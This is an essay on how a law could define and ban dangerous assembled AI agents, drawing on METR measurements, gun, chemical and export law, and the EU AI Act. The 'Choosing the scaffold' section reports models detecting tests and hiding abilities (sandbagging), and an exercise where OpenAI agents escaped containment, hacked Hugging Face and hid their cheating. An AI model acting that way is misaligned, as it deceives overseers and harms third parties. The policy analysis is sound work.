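A corporate lawyer raised a more basic objection on the forum LessWrong in September 2025. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* criticises proposals to ban any AI that could lead to human extinction. The lawyer argues that if the outcome defines the offence, nobody can prove the offence until the outcome has happened, by which time nobody would be left to enforce the law. The lawyer wants strict liability, which does not depend on fault or intent, for building systems with specified dangerous abilities. These might include copying themselves without help, acquiring resources on a large scale, and deceiving systematically.

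The post also argues that vagueness may be worse here than in ordinary law. Courts can tolerate an unclear line between murder and manslaughter because one mistaken verdict does not end civilisation. A ban enforced by fines would encourage companies to do as much as the rules allow, as multinationals do with tax. By the lawyer's rough estimate, multinationals avoid perhaps 80 percent of the tax the law was meant to collect, and they can prove with audited books that they broke no rule.

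The lawyer's model is nuclear law, with its figures of 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that carry 500 kg over 300 km. The comparison is weaker than it looks because none of these figures is itself a ban. International inspectors use the quantities of material to plan their checks, and the missile figures come from export guidelines. The figures also rest on known physics, while nobody knows the equivalent of a critical mass for AI.

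Commenters disputed how common the mistake is. One replied that most proposals he had seen used training compute or numbers of chips, and the lawyer agreed that the original claim was probably too broad. The Sanders and Casar summary is an intermediate case. Its second test is whether a system can plan and carry out humanity's disempowerment, so in principle the ban applies before any disaster. But a tester could not safely let a system try, and would have to infer the answer from lesser abilities.

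Other commenters defended broad or vague rules. One suggested starting with a definition that is obviously too wide and narrowing it as knowledge improves, since waiting for a precise one would use up the time left to act. Another proposed treating every system as AGI unless it belongs to a class that is verifiably incapable, such as models trained only on protein structures. A critic answered that the same logic would classify a glass of tap water as a nuclear weapon, because nobody has verified that it contains no nuclear material. A third commenter pointed out that simple exclusions solve most of that problem, such as exempting anything lighter than a kilogram because it is below the smallest critical mass. Such exclusions could work for AI too, but only for systems far below the forbidden level of capability.

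A commenter who works in Tokyo argued that vague rules can work, citing Japan's tax authority. It keeps its limits ambiguous and publishes answers to companies' questions, but it is not bound by those answers when a company exploits a loophole in bad faith. The lawyer replied that companies could move their most dangerous work to countries with looser rules. They could do that under a precise law too, so the objection applies to any national ban. The better argument for precision is that people who could go to prison for breaking a law should be able to tell what it forbids.

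A precise definition also has to describe the right thing. One commenter argued that the US assault weapons ban, which listed models and features precisely, mostly regulated how guns looked. The precursors in the Sanders–Casar bill carry a similar risk. According to Roll Call, they include a system's capacity to deceive humans and its capacity to modify its own functions. A poker program that bluffs deceives humans, and a programming agent that edits its own scaffold modifies its functions.

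### A sample definition

The following definition combines a measurable ability with a ready-conversion test. The figures are only illustrations.

> "Restricted agent" means one or more AI models, with any software that runs or connects them, that work on a common task under common control and that (a) can complete, without a person making the important decisions, at least half of a set of test tasks that would each take a skilled person 40 hours, in at least five of ten listed fields; or (b) can readily be made to do so. "Readily" means that a competent programmer could do the remaining work within 40 hours and for $10,000, using models, software and instructions that the public can obtain or that the holder already has. A person makes a decision only if they have the time, information and authority to reject what the system proposes. A model is not a restricted agent merely because someone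 could connect it to another model that would meet the test without it.

The definition of "readily" uses four of the factors in the American rule on gun kits: time, skill, cost and the availability of missing parts. Courts could compare a gun kit with the starter gun, but AI law has no comparable example. The sample definition therefore gives numbers. A regulator could lower these more easily than it could rewrite the whole definition.

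The money limit also controls how much retraining counts as conversion. At a rental price of $2 an hour, $10,000 buys 5,000 hours on an H100 chip. Running at 40 percent of its top speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, the chip would perform about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP in that time. That is enough to fine-tune a model but not to train a new specialist as large as those in the earlier examples, which took 10²⁴ FLOP.

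### Five hard cases

A chat model without tools only writes text, so it does not meet part (a) of the definition. Whether it meets part (b) depends on how good the model is. Anyone can download a free scaffold in minutes, so if the model would pass the test inside one, it is already a restricted agent on the day of its release. Aguirre lists GPT-4 as a system without strong autonomy, although programmers put it into public scaffolds within weeks of its release in 2023. His classification is right only because GPT-4 did badly at long tasks even inside those scaffolds.

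A user who puts a capable chat model into a public scaffold has made a restricted agent, because the combination meets part (a). The bare model was already a restricted agent, so its developer gains nothing by copying gun-kit sellers and leaving the last step to the customer. The scaffold by itself remains lawful because the definition requires at least one model.

Compute limits miss a system made of specialised models that are each under the cap and are coordinated by a planner. Once someone has connected the models and the system passes the test, the definition covers it regardless of how much computation went into each model. Before the models are connected, whether they are restricted depends on how easily their owners could get a planner. If writing one would take a team of engineers three months, the separate models are not readily convertible. If someone then publishes a good planner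 as free software, the same models become restricted overnight, although their owners have changed nothing. A statute would need to give these owners a grace period, and someone would have to notify them of the change.

The last sentence of the sample keeps a small translation model from being restricted merely because someone could connect it to a powerful agent that needs no translator. It rightly does not exempt a specialist that the team cannot do without.

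An agent can look supervised when a person approves its every step without reading it. A log of approval times would show, for example, that a clerk who approved 3,000 steps in an eight-hour day spent less than ten seconds on each. Under the sample, those approvals are not decisions, so the agent is covered. A similar agent whose supervisor reads the steps carefully is a harder problem, because a programmer could replace the supervisor with a line of code that always answers yes. Read literally, part (b) therefore also covers the supervised systems that Aguirre wants to encourage.

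One remedy is to count a safeguard only if removing it would take more time and money than the rule allows. An agent that runs on its developer's servers could meet that condition because the customer cannot reach the approval code, but an agent built from downloaded weights usually could not. Aguirre's liability plan similarly exempts "passive" AI only if it remains unable to do complex tasks alone "even under modest modification".

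A self-driving fleet operates for millions of hours without a person making each decision. Aguirre counts autonomous vehicles as strong in autonomy but not in generality, which keeps them out of his highest tiers. The sample leaves them out because driving is one field and because a million short trips do not count as one 40-hour task. No programmer with $10,000 could adapt a driving model to office work. If the cars also carried a general language model to talk to passengers, that model would need its own test, and the law would treat it like any other chat model.

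### Measuring the ability

All of these answers assume that someone can test a system before it does harm. *A Narrow Path*, however, states that nobody can predict the intelligence of advanced AI before developing it and that methods for measuring it afterwards are very limited. A developer could therefore spend a year training a model in good faith and then discover that it is illegal. Testing before release also does not prevent a company from using a system internally. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill defines deployment as giving access to a system outside the developer's custody, so a developer could run an untested agent on its own work.

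The closest thing to a measure of the sample's 40-hour tasks comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR timed skilled people on mostly software tasks, ran models on the same tasks, and estimated the task length at which each model succeeds in 50% of attempts. That length was about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the figure for the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

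A legislator could write a limit in these units, but the choice of success rate would affect which models it covers. METR estimated in November 2025 that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded half the time on tasks of about 4 hours 49 minutes, but 80 percent of the time only on tasks of about 27 minutes. A one-hour limit would restrict the model if the law used the 50 percent success rate, but permit it if the law used the 80 percent rate.

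The longer figure was also uncertain, with a range from under two hours to more than 20. In February 2026 METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours, with a range from 6 to 98, and called the estimate extremely noisy because the model could already do nearly all of the tasks. A court would struggle to rely on a measurement that might be off by a factor of six. Success on well-defined software tasks with automatic scoring is also weak evidence that a system can negotiate a contract or run a laboratory.

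A better set of tasks would take a lot of work. Timing three people on each of 100 tasks that last 40 hours takes 12,000 hours, or more than six years of one person's work. Testers would also have to keep the tasks secret and replace any that leaked. With a smaller set, chance affects the score more. If a system completes 20 of 40 tasks, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35 to 65 percent, which could put it on either side of the legal line.

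Dan Hendrycks, Yoshua Bengio and many others proposed a scored definition of AGI because the term had become a "constantly moving goalpost", according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #64*. Their paper measures generality by comparing a model with a well-educated adult in ten areas of cognition, and scores GPT-4 at 27 percent and GPT-5 at 57 percent. It treats search tools and very long inputs as ways of masking a model's poor memory. That makes sense for studying the model itself, but a law against assembled agents needs to count these aids as part of what an agent can do, because they can make it just as dangerous as built-in memory would.

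### Choosing the scaffold

The tester's choice of scaffold can determine whether a model falls under a legal limit. On the programming tasks described earlier, a limit of 30 percent would cover GPT-5 in one scaffold but not in the other. A developer allowed to choose the scaffold could pick a poor one to avoid the limit. A single official scaffold would be fairer, but developers could then train models to do badly in it and well in their own.

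The words "can readily be made" suggest testing a model with the best scaffold the public can obtain and whatever fine-tuning the money limit allows. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill similarly requires that tests of safeguards "match or exceed" the attack techniques officials expect in the real world. But the best scaffold improves after a model's release, so a model that passed in January might fail in June, and a developer that had published the weights could not take them back.

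Models may also notice that they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish test transcripts from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while a human comparison group scored 0.92. A model that recognises a test could underperform in it, though it won't necessarily. Fine-tuning offers some protection against this. Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, and found that fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough to restore it. But they had hidden the ability themselves and knew what to look for, which a regulator would not.

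A test can also err in the other direction, by overstating an agent's skill. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes a safety exercise in which over a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment. The agents acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' rules and tried to hide the cheating. Their answers would have overstated their skill at the assigned task, while the break-in demonstrated an ability that a score on that task would not have measured. Testers therefore have to review what the agents did as well as mark their answers.

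### Whether the definition covers everything

The ready-conversion test would not ban weak general models, even though scaffolds are free, because conversion supplies tools and memory but not much skill. Even the best scaffold left GPT-4o far behind the Claude Opus models. For weak models, this answers the possible objection that the test would ban every general model and so make the rest of the sample pointless.

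For strong models the criticism is largely right. If the bare model can do the work, the scaffold matters little, and the definition becomes a limit on how capable a general model may be. Whether that limit is reasonable depends on the length and difficulty of the test tasks. METR's figure for the best models on software tasks was 14.5 hours in early 2026. If it doubled every seven months, it would reach 40 hours in about ten months. A 40-hour limit written that February would then come close to covering every leading model by the end of the year, if they did equally well in four other fields.

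That would suit a legislator who wants to stop the leading companies, but not one who wants powerful tools to remain lawful. A higher limit would keep more tools lawful but would require longer and less reliable tests. A limit on general ability also cannot separate good uses from bad ones, since an agent that can run a drug trial for a week can probably run a fraud for just as long.

### Which models count as one system

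Before testing an agent, officials have to decide which components are part of it. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill defines an AI system as "a particular model, program, or tool". A planner that directs ten models is a particular program, so it might qualify. But the testing duty applies to a system "trained using" more than 10²⁶ operations, which seems to exclude the planner because nobody trained it.

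A commenter on the LessWrong post mentioned a definition by the researcher Holden Karnofsky. It covers any process that automates most of the work of scientific and technological progress, whether one AI does it or many do it together. But the definition sets no limit on how many AIs can count as part of one process. AI agents belonging to thousands of companies already read each other's web pages and messages, and a court could hardly treat all of them as one agent.

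Under the sample, agents count as one system only if they share a task and are under common control. A thousand customers who each rent a copy of the same model for their own work have a thousand systems, even though the weights are identical. If one customer sets a thousand copies to work on one problem, they are one system, and the tester should test them together. The OpenAI agents in the Hugging Face incident would count as one system because one company ran them on one exercise.

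One part can belong to more than one system. Another commenter gave the example of two carpenters who share a saw, neither of whom could cut wood without it. Similarly, a single planner on a public server might direct hundreds of separate teams. Shutting it down would disable all of them, including the lawful ones.

The rule of common control doesn't cover agents with different owners that begin to cooperate on something none of the owners planned. *Distributional AGI Safety* predicts that general ability will appear in such a network. Officials could make control easier to prove by looking at who pays for the agents and who can switch them off, but in an open market there may be nobody who can switch off the whole network.

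An agent can have several makers. One company may train the base model, another fine-tune it, a volunteer write the scaffold, and a customer connect them on rented servers. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill spreads responsibility widely by counting as a developer anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" a covered system. Aguirre would make those who train and operate a highly autonomous, general and capable system strictly liable for harm, jointly and severally. An injured person could then claim the full amount from any one of them and leave them to divide the cost.

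Joint liability works after an accident, when a court can trace what happened. For a ban, separate duties would be fairer. The person who connects and runs the parts would be responsible for making the agent, and the model's developer for whether the model was readily convertible at release, given the parts then available. A volunteer who wrote a free scaffold would usually have no duty, because a developer can test its own model but the volunteer doesn't know which models people will use with the scaffold. This departs from the strict liability that the LessWrong post recommends. It protects amateurs who could never do 12,000 hours of testing, but it also gives companies a reason to let amateurs connect the parts.

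### The threshold beside the definition

A capability-based definition can be enough on its own once an agent exists and officials have access to it. They could test the agent and order its operator to stop running it, without knowing how much computation was used to train any of its models. After an accident, a court could also use the definition to decide whether strict liability applies.

A definition based on capability is much less useful for finding agents that nobody has reported, or for telling a developer whether it may begin a training run. A measurable threshold can do both if crossing it triggers a test instead of deciding the outcome. The EU comes closest to this, because its threshold creates only a presumption and officials can also designate a model below it. The Hawley–Blumenthal threshold does not cover teams of smaller models. Aguirre's safe harbour for models trained and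 run at least ten times below his caps would also exempt such teams if officials applied it to each model instead of to the whole system.

A threshold for teams of models would have to be based on the chips that run them. A draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) sets its limit at clusters equivalent to 16 H100 chips, to exclude most household and personal use, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026). By the rough arithmetic used earlier for Aguirre's cap on rate, those chips could in principle run 800 copies of a model with 2 × 10¹¹ active parameters. Aguirre's reporting level, 1 percent of his cap, would allow 50,000 copies before anyone had to report.

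Officials would find more agents with the lower limit, but it would also cover many ordinary businesses, because 16 H100s cost only about $32 an hour to rent at the price assumed above. Not all of these businesses could pay for a full test. An operator above the limit might instead declare what it runs and let officials try a few short tasks, and only systems that do well would go on to the long tests. Officials would still need to add up the chips that one operator rents under different names, because 800 agents can exchange text as easily from four accounts as from one.

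## Which legal techniques could carry over to AI

Each of the seven cases relied on a condition that may not hold for AI.

| Case | Technique | What it covered | What still got through | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gun kits | Regulating the frame, even unfinished | Kits that a beginner can complete | Raw blanks and guns printed at home | The key part is hard to make |
| Parts of banned weapons | Treating a set of parts as the weapon | A full set under one person's control | Parts split between strangers | Few people have an innocent reason to own the set |
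| Conversion devices | Defining the weapon by function | Pistol switches, even unattached | Bump stocks and home-printed switches | The function stays tied to the harm |
| Drug precursors | Listing families of chemicals | Variants that nobody has yet made | Chemicals outside the family | Variants share a structure and have little lawful use |
| Chemical weapons | Banning by purpose | Any toxic chemical or precursor | Sales with a plausible cover story | Someone can establish the purpose |
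| Unlisted exports | Requiring a licence if the exporter knows of a forbidden use | Ordinary goods | Goods bought through middlemen | The exporter can learn the end use |
| Computers and chips | Setting thresholds, later with totals | Powerful machines, divided chips, large rented clusters | Linked ordinary computers, unlinked data centres | Someone can see the total |

Little has been published on whether these techniques would suit AI, and most of it concerns arms control and export law. Almost none of it seems to cover gun kits or drug families, although they are closer to the problem of building a forbidden agent from permitted models.

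### Chips, weights and hosted access

A rule on one key part works if nobody can build the item without that part and few people can make or copy that part. An AI agent has three possible key parts: the chips it runs on, the weights of its models, and access to hosted models, which a supplier runs on its own computers.

Chips meet the condition best. In Keep the Future Human, Aguirre compares large amounts of computing power to enriched uranium, because both are scarce, expensive and hard to produce. Unlike uranium, a chip can contain its own controls, such as a lock that stops it from working outside an approved location. Aguirre concedes that as chips get faster, a fixed limit on computing power would cover smaller and smaller clusters, and eventually single chips.

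Weights do not meet the condition well because anyone with a copy can make another. A model with 200 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 400 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive. The United States still tried to control them. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* describes a January 2025 rule that required a licence to export the weights of unpublished models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and in November 2026 it formally removed the control on weights, according to Morrison Foerster. Even in force, the rule would not have covered a team of models each trained with slightly fewer operations than the threshold.

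A control on weights also does not stop foreign users from using a hosted model (Just Security). The government can restrict access to the hosted model instead. On 12 June 2026, BIS ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it could not reliably screen users by nationality (Hoefer, 2026, *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*). Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, calls the order the first known use of export powers of this kind. The Commerce Department withdrew the order after 18 days (Cybersecurity News, 2026).

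The episode shows that restricting hosted access works quickly but can affect far more people than intended. Hoefer also distinguishes two grounds for such an order. Officials can restrict a model only if it lets an adversary do something that other available models do not, or they can restrict any model with a sensitive capability, however common. The first test keeps restrictions rare, but it would work poorly for components, because a capped model may add almost nothing to what is already on the market and still be the last part a builder needs.

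### Sets of parts and families of models

The machine gun clause applies whatever the owner intends. The same rule would not work for AI, because many software companies already have all the parts of an agent (a general model, some tools and a scaffold). A law on AI would have to apply only once someone had connected the parts, or require evidence that they meant to.

EU officials have taken a similar approach to "high-risk" systems, an AI Act category that includes software for choosing job applicants or deciding on credit. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that the European Commission's draft guidelines on this category cover interconnected and agentic systems that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose. A company therefore could not avoid the category by splitting a hiring system into several harmless-looking programs. But a powerful general agent with no high-risk purpose could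 still fall outside it.

Family scheduling is most promising for AI when a regulator has already found one model too dangerous to release and wants to ban everything derived from it, including fine-tuned and distilled models. An examiner who has the weights of the original and the suspected copy can often recognise a fine-tuned model, because fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, but a distilled model's weights need not resemble the original's. The condition on lawful use is harder to meet, because developers adapt AI models for many ordinary purposes, whereas designer precursors have very few lawful users. The technique also does not suit a group of three models from unrelated developers, because they are not a family.

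### Purpose and knowledge

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes the Chemical Weapons Convention as a model for controlling AI computation, arguing that it works even where harmful use is hard to tell from legitimate use. This overstates the Convention's success, since German and British officials long approved chemical sales to Syria based on plausible explanations. The Convention's institutions are easier to recommend. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a set of case studies on security agreements, notes that members can restrict or suspend the rights of a state that fails to correct a violation.

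The Convention's test of quantity might also be useful. If a company said it was running a small customer-service chatbot but rented 10,000 chips, a regulator could reasonably ask why. However, the company could change an agent's purpose with a single instruction, without buying anything. A ban by purpose would also not cover a builder who wants an agent for ordinary business and then loses control of it, one of the main dangers Aguirre's caps are meant to prevent.

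The EU's AI Act already relies on purpose, which officials judge largely from a provider's own documents. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system marketed as broadly useful counts as high-risk if its provider does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them. ATF took a similar view of silencers labelled as cleaning products. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and providers make the first assessment themselves.

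The EU has also adopted something close to a ready-conversion test. Since 2 December 2026, it has banned certain AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexual images of identifiable people. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, a provider can break the ban without intending such use if the system can foreseeably produce this material "without requiring significant technical modification" and lacks adequate safeguards. This wording may be harder to apply to agents, because a tester can check for a forbidden image far more quickly than for the ability to work alone for a week.

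Catch-all clauses already apply to AI in a limited way. Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, explains that they can cover unlisted models and training data meant for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or for military use in a country under a UN arms embargo. Researchers at CSET, a Georgetown University policy centre, have argued for using the American clauses against some military threats from AI. Lawmakers would have to add the assembly of a forbidden AI agent to the listed end uses and decide how to treat the general exemption for software and information in the public domain.

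Red-flag checks depend mainly on the supplier being able to learn what the customer is doing. A developer that publishes its model's weights usually can't, but one that hosts the model can see the requests. It might treat requests as a red flag if they consist mostly of another model's output, or arrive day and night with no sign that a person is involved. Many lawful customers would fit this description, so a match would justify asking the customer a question but not closing the account.

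### How AI differs from guns and chemicals

Police who seize a gun or a drum of chemicals take it out of circulation, but deleting one copy of a model leaves the others available. The instructions for assembling an agent are public, because programmers share scaffolds as free software. Gun kits also came with public instructions, but the buyer still had to build the gun.

AI can now do much of the assembly itself. An agent that writes software can write a scaffold, open accounts with model suppliers and connect the models. Builders therefore need less skill, so more sets of parts would count as readily convertible. Rules based on intent or knowledge also become harder to apply, because a manager might ask an agent to finish a project and never learn that it had rented two other models to help.

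*How to Count AIs*, a legal article on liability, points out that a "single" agent is already often made up of several models. It argues that the law must be able to tie every action by an AI to a responsible human, and proposes doing this through a new kind of corporation that humans own and AIs run. A simpler measure would be to hold account holders responsible for whatever their agents rent.

Other differences make AI easier to control. The most advanced chips come from a handful of companies, and large numbers of them fill buildings that are hard to hide. An agent also needs computing power for as long as it runs. If it depends on a hosted model, it stops working when the supplier withdraws that model, unless the builder has a replacement, whereas a gun keeps working after its manufacturer closes. These advantages are greatest for large systems, since the chips for a few hundred agents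 would fit in a small room.

### Supplier duties and customer checks in late 2026

Under the amended text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a company takes on a provider's duties if it puts its own name on someone else's high-risk AI system, substantially modifies one, or changes another system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. Article 25 therefore makes a business responsible for the result when it does the last step itself, whereas American gun law exempted hobbyists who did the last step of making a gun.

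The original provider must then help the new one by supplying technical documentation, describing known failures and giving access for testing. This duty does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one. The exception is fair to an original provider that never agreed to the new use, but it can leave the new provider without the information needed to make the system safe.

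Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with each supplier of its models, tools and other components. People who publish free, open-source tools are exempt, but developers of general-purpose models are not, even if they publish their models. The same division would suit a law on assembled agents, since it would exempt volunteers who write free scaffolds.

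None of these duties applies yet. In July 2026, the EU postponed its high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. When CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* appeared in June 2026, the AI Office was still writing guidelines on suppliers' responsibilities and substantial modification.

American customer checks come from export law. A January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026) requires a company that wants to ship certain chips to China or Macau to show that the recipient will use "rigorous Know Your Customer" procedures to prevent unauthorised remote access. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains that, if the recipient rents out computing power, the rule also requires a commitment not to pass weights trained on the chips to undisclosed users without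 permission. These checks cover who the customer is and where the weights go, but they do not require anyone to ask whether the customer is combining models.

An earlier American rule, BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule*, focused more on what customers were building. It told cloud companies that helping to train a controlled model for a company based outside a list of favoured countries was a red flag. That warning depended on the control on model weights, which BIS has since removed.

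### Three rented models

Suppose a French company rents a planning model, a programming model and a model that reads documents, each hosted by a different supplier. The developers trained the models separately, using 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP for each. The company connects them with its own scaffold to form an agent, which it at first uses only to write in-house software. A few months later, it starts selling the agent to employers for ranking job applicants.

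The table compares the AI Act with a hypothetical law that combines Aguirre's cap, a capability test and reports from suppliers:

| Date | What the company does | Who must notice under the AI Act | Who would have to notice under the combined law |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | Opens three accounts | Nobody | Each supplier, which must verify who the customer is |
| February 2027 | Connects the models | Nobody besides the company | The company, before it runs the agent |
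| March 2027 | Runs the agent day and night | Nobody besides the company | An authority that compares the suppliers' reports |
| June 2027 | Starts selling it to rank applicants | The company, though high-risk duties have not begun | The company, which must tell the authority and all three suppliers |

In February the company would have to add up the training compute behind the agent's output, which comes to 3 × 4 × 10²⁶ = 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is over the cap of 10²⁷, so the first output that draws on all three models would be illegal. Each supplier could certify its own figure, but only the company would know that the three figures had to be added together. The company would therefore need to do the sum and test the agent's abilities before using it.

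Under the AI Act, the company has made something new by connecting the models. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that a general-purpose model is not an AI system by itself but becomes part of one when someone adds components such as a user interface. Under the definition reproduced with the AI Act's *Recital 88*, a company that develops a system and puts it into service under its own name is its provider. But being a provider does not oblige the company to report that it has combined three models.

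The company may not know its own agent well either. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that businesses building on general-purpose models depend on their suppliers' assurances about how the models behave. Nannini and Smith (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, recommend that a provider start with a full inventory of an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. Such an inventory would list all three models, and an inspector could ask to see it, but it would be of little use if nobody thought to inspect the company.

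Reports from suppliers are meant to catch a company that doesn't count honestly. Suppose each supplier must report any customer using more than 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, which is 1 percent of Aguirre's cap on rate. A company that uses 4 × 10¹⁷ with each of three suppliers has a total of 1.2 × 10¹⁸, but no supplier has to report it. A reporting level of 10¹⁷ would catch all three accounts. The company could then spread its work over more suppliers or open accounts under other names, so the authority would need to know who really owned each account.

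By June the agent has a high-risk purpose. Even if the company is still selling it when the high-risk duties begin in December 2027, it may not have to comply. Cooley explains that a type of system already lawfully on the market takes on no new obligations unless its design changes significantly. If the duties do apply, each supplier should learn about the hiring product when it negotiates its written agreement, but Article 25 does not require the company to tell each supplier about the other two.

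Supervision is also divided. The EU's AI Office has exclusive power over a system built on a general-purpose model only if the same company or corporate group developed both. A national authority would therefore normally supervise the French company's agent, while the AI Office would supervise the suppliers' models.

A few changes to the example would make the agent harder to notice. If the company downloaded one of the models, that model's supplier would see no requests. If the three suppliers were in different countries, no national authority would receive all the reports. *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* finds strong benefits in international oversight of companies that provide computing power, and this example illustrates one reason. If the company had kept using the agent only to write software and never sold it to employers, the high-risk rules might never have applied,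 though the agent would have been just as capable.

### Privacy, open research and concentration of power

An authority that compares accounts across suppliers would build up a record of who uses AI and how much. Keep the Future Human answers this privacy objection by proposing to limit oversight to measurements of computing, with no access to data or models, and to let the public inspect the monitoring software. That is a good answer for a cap enforced through chips, but it doesn't work for a catch-all duty, because a supplier can't judge a customer's purpose without looking at some of its requests. As a compromise, suppliers could report only customers' identities and amounts of use, and the authority would need a court order to read anything else. This would protect customers better, but the authority would have weaker evidence when deciding whom to investigate.

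Researchers have a different worry because they depend on publishing and sharing models. CEPA's *Curbing Code* reports objections that export controls on models would be impractical and might violate the First Amendment, which gives source code some protection. Brockmann likewise warns that controls could not cover every transfer of widely useful models without seriously disrupting AI development and trade. Lawmakers could address much of this objection by exempting scaffolds, research papers and small models. Large models just under the cap are harder to handle. Allowing developers to publish the weights would let anyone use these models as components without a supplier monitoring their use, but prohibiting publication would deny independent researchers some of the models they most need to study.

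Controls could also give a few companies and officials a lot of power. Large suppliers can afford customer checks more easily than small ones, and a business that relies on hosted models can lose access overnight, as Anthropic's customers did in June 2026. Aguirre replies that hardware limits do not determine how people develop AI software and are compatible with decentralised or public AI. This argument is more convincing for a cap that affects only the largest systems than for rules that push everyone towards hosted models. Hoefer's complaint about the June order is that the government had tested advanced models but had never published a standard explaining which findings would lead to which restrictions. One safeguard would be to publish such a standard and provide a quick right of appeal, so that customers would at least know what had triggered a cut-off and could challenge it.
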